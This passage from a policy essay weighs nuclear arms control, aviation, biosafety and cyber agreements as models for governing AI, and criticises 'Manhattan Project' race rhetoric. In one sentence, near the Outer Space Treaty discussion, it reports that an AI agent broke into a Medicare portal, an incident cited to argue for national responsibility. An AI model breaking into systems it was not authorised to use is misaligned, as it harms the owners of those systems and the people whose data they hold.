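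These tests are weak, since someone who had never heard of the Moscow hotline might also expect talking to be easier than disarming. They are still better than asking whether AI is "like" a bomb, because they can be checked against events.

The nuclear lessons are also hard to know because there was only one Cold War to study, and people draw opposite conclusions from the same events. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) concludes from the Manhattan Project that America needs talent and steady research funding to keep up, while an article in Common Dreams concludes that America should stop seeking safety by outpacing its rivals.

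Even the familiar account of arms control is in dispute. *Strange Stability*, a book by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson, describes experts who argued for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers, according to a 2026 review with the same title. If Wilson is right, some of what they taught about stability may have suited their clients.

### Aviation, biology and cyber conflict

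Other fields offer better guidance where nuclear history is weak. Aviation has a large private industry and a long record of accidents that investigators have studied openly, whereas armed forces often kept nuclear accidents secret. Hatz describes a proposal to adapt the reporting systems of aviation and nuclear power, with AI developers deciding in advance which events they must report. Horowitz and Kahn also prefer bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization as models, because they manage technology that is already widely available. But much of what is known about aviation safety comes from studying crashes, and this approach works much less well if the first serious accident is a catastrophe than if the worst one kills a few hundred people.

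Biology is closer to AI than nuclear power is, because the same research on a dangerous virus can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Klyman and Piliero want AI companies to assess an advanced system's risks in a secure facility before releasing it, as laboratories do for research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. They also suggest that one agency authorise high-risk laboratories and another be able to shut them down. The international ban on biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining.

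When governments can't restrict a technology, they can try to restrict how it is used, as they have with cyberattacks. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their countries would not use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property. Klyman and Piliero propose a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Such promises don't go out of date when the technology changes, but they are easy to break in secret. Rehman writes that the United States and China have both run extensive hacking campaigns to steal AI data and intellectual property.

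Klyman and Piliero's best suggestion may come from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States would have had to answer to Australia for the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, and so would have had a strong reason to make OpenAI report the break-in sooner.

These fields have little to teach about two hostile governments that could destroy each other and still had to cooperate, so nuclear history is the better guide there. Aviation and biology are better guides to what should happen inside a company, and the rules for companies may need to come first. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

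### Does nuclear language encourage a race?

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post by his department that read, "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN."

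McNamara thinks that leaders who describe AI as an arms race make the competition more intense and less safe. Vladimir Putin, for example, has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear programme. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the nuclear arms race.

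Talk of an AI race probably does more to justify a race than to start one, though it is hard to tell how much it matters. AI companies would compete for customers whatever officials said, and the administration that talks about winning also agreed to an incident channel with Beijing.

The Manhattan Project is also a strange argument for racing to build advanced AI. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build the bomb first, but the German programme was never close. An official who cites the project should ask how close the rival is.

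Hatz replies that policymakers already use the comparison, so scholars should keep examining it critically. The European Leadership Network likewise wants nuclear policy experts to help shape AI policy, even though it calls nuclear weapons "totally unique". If these experts stayed silent, officials would probably go on citing the Manhattan Project and hear less about the test ban. But this is only a reason to correct bad comparisons, not to make new ones. Governments don't have to describe AI as a weapon to copy the 1971 accidents agreement's list of events that require a call.
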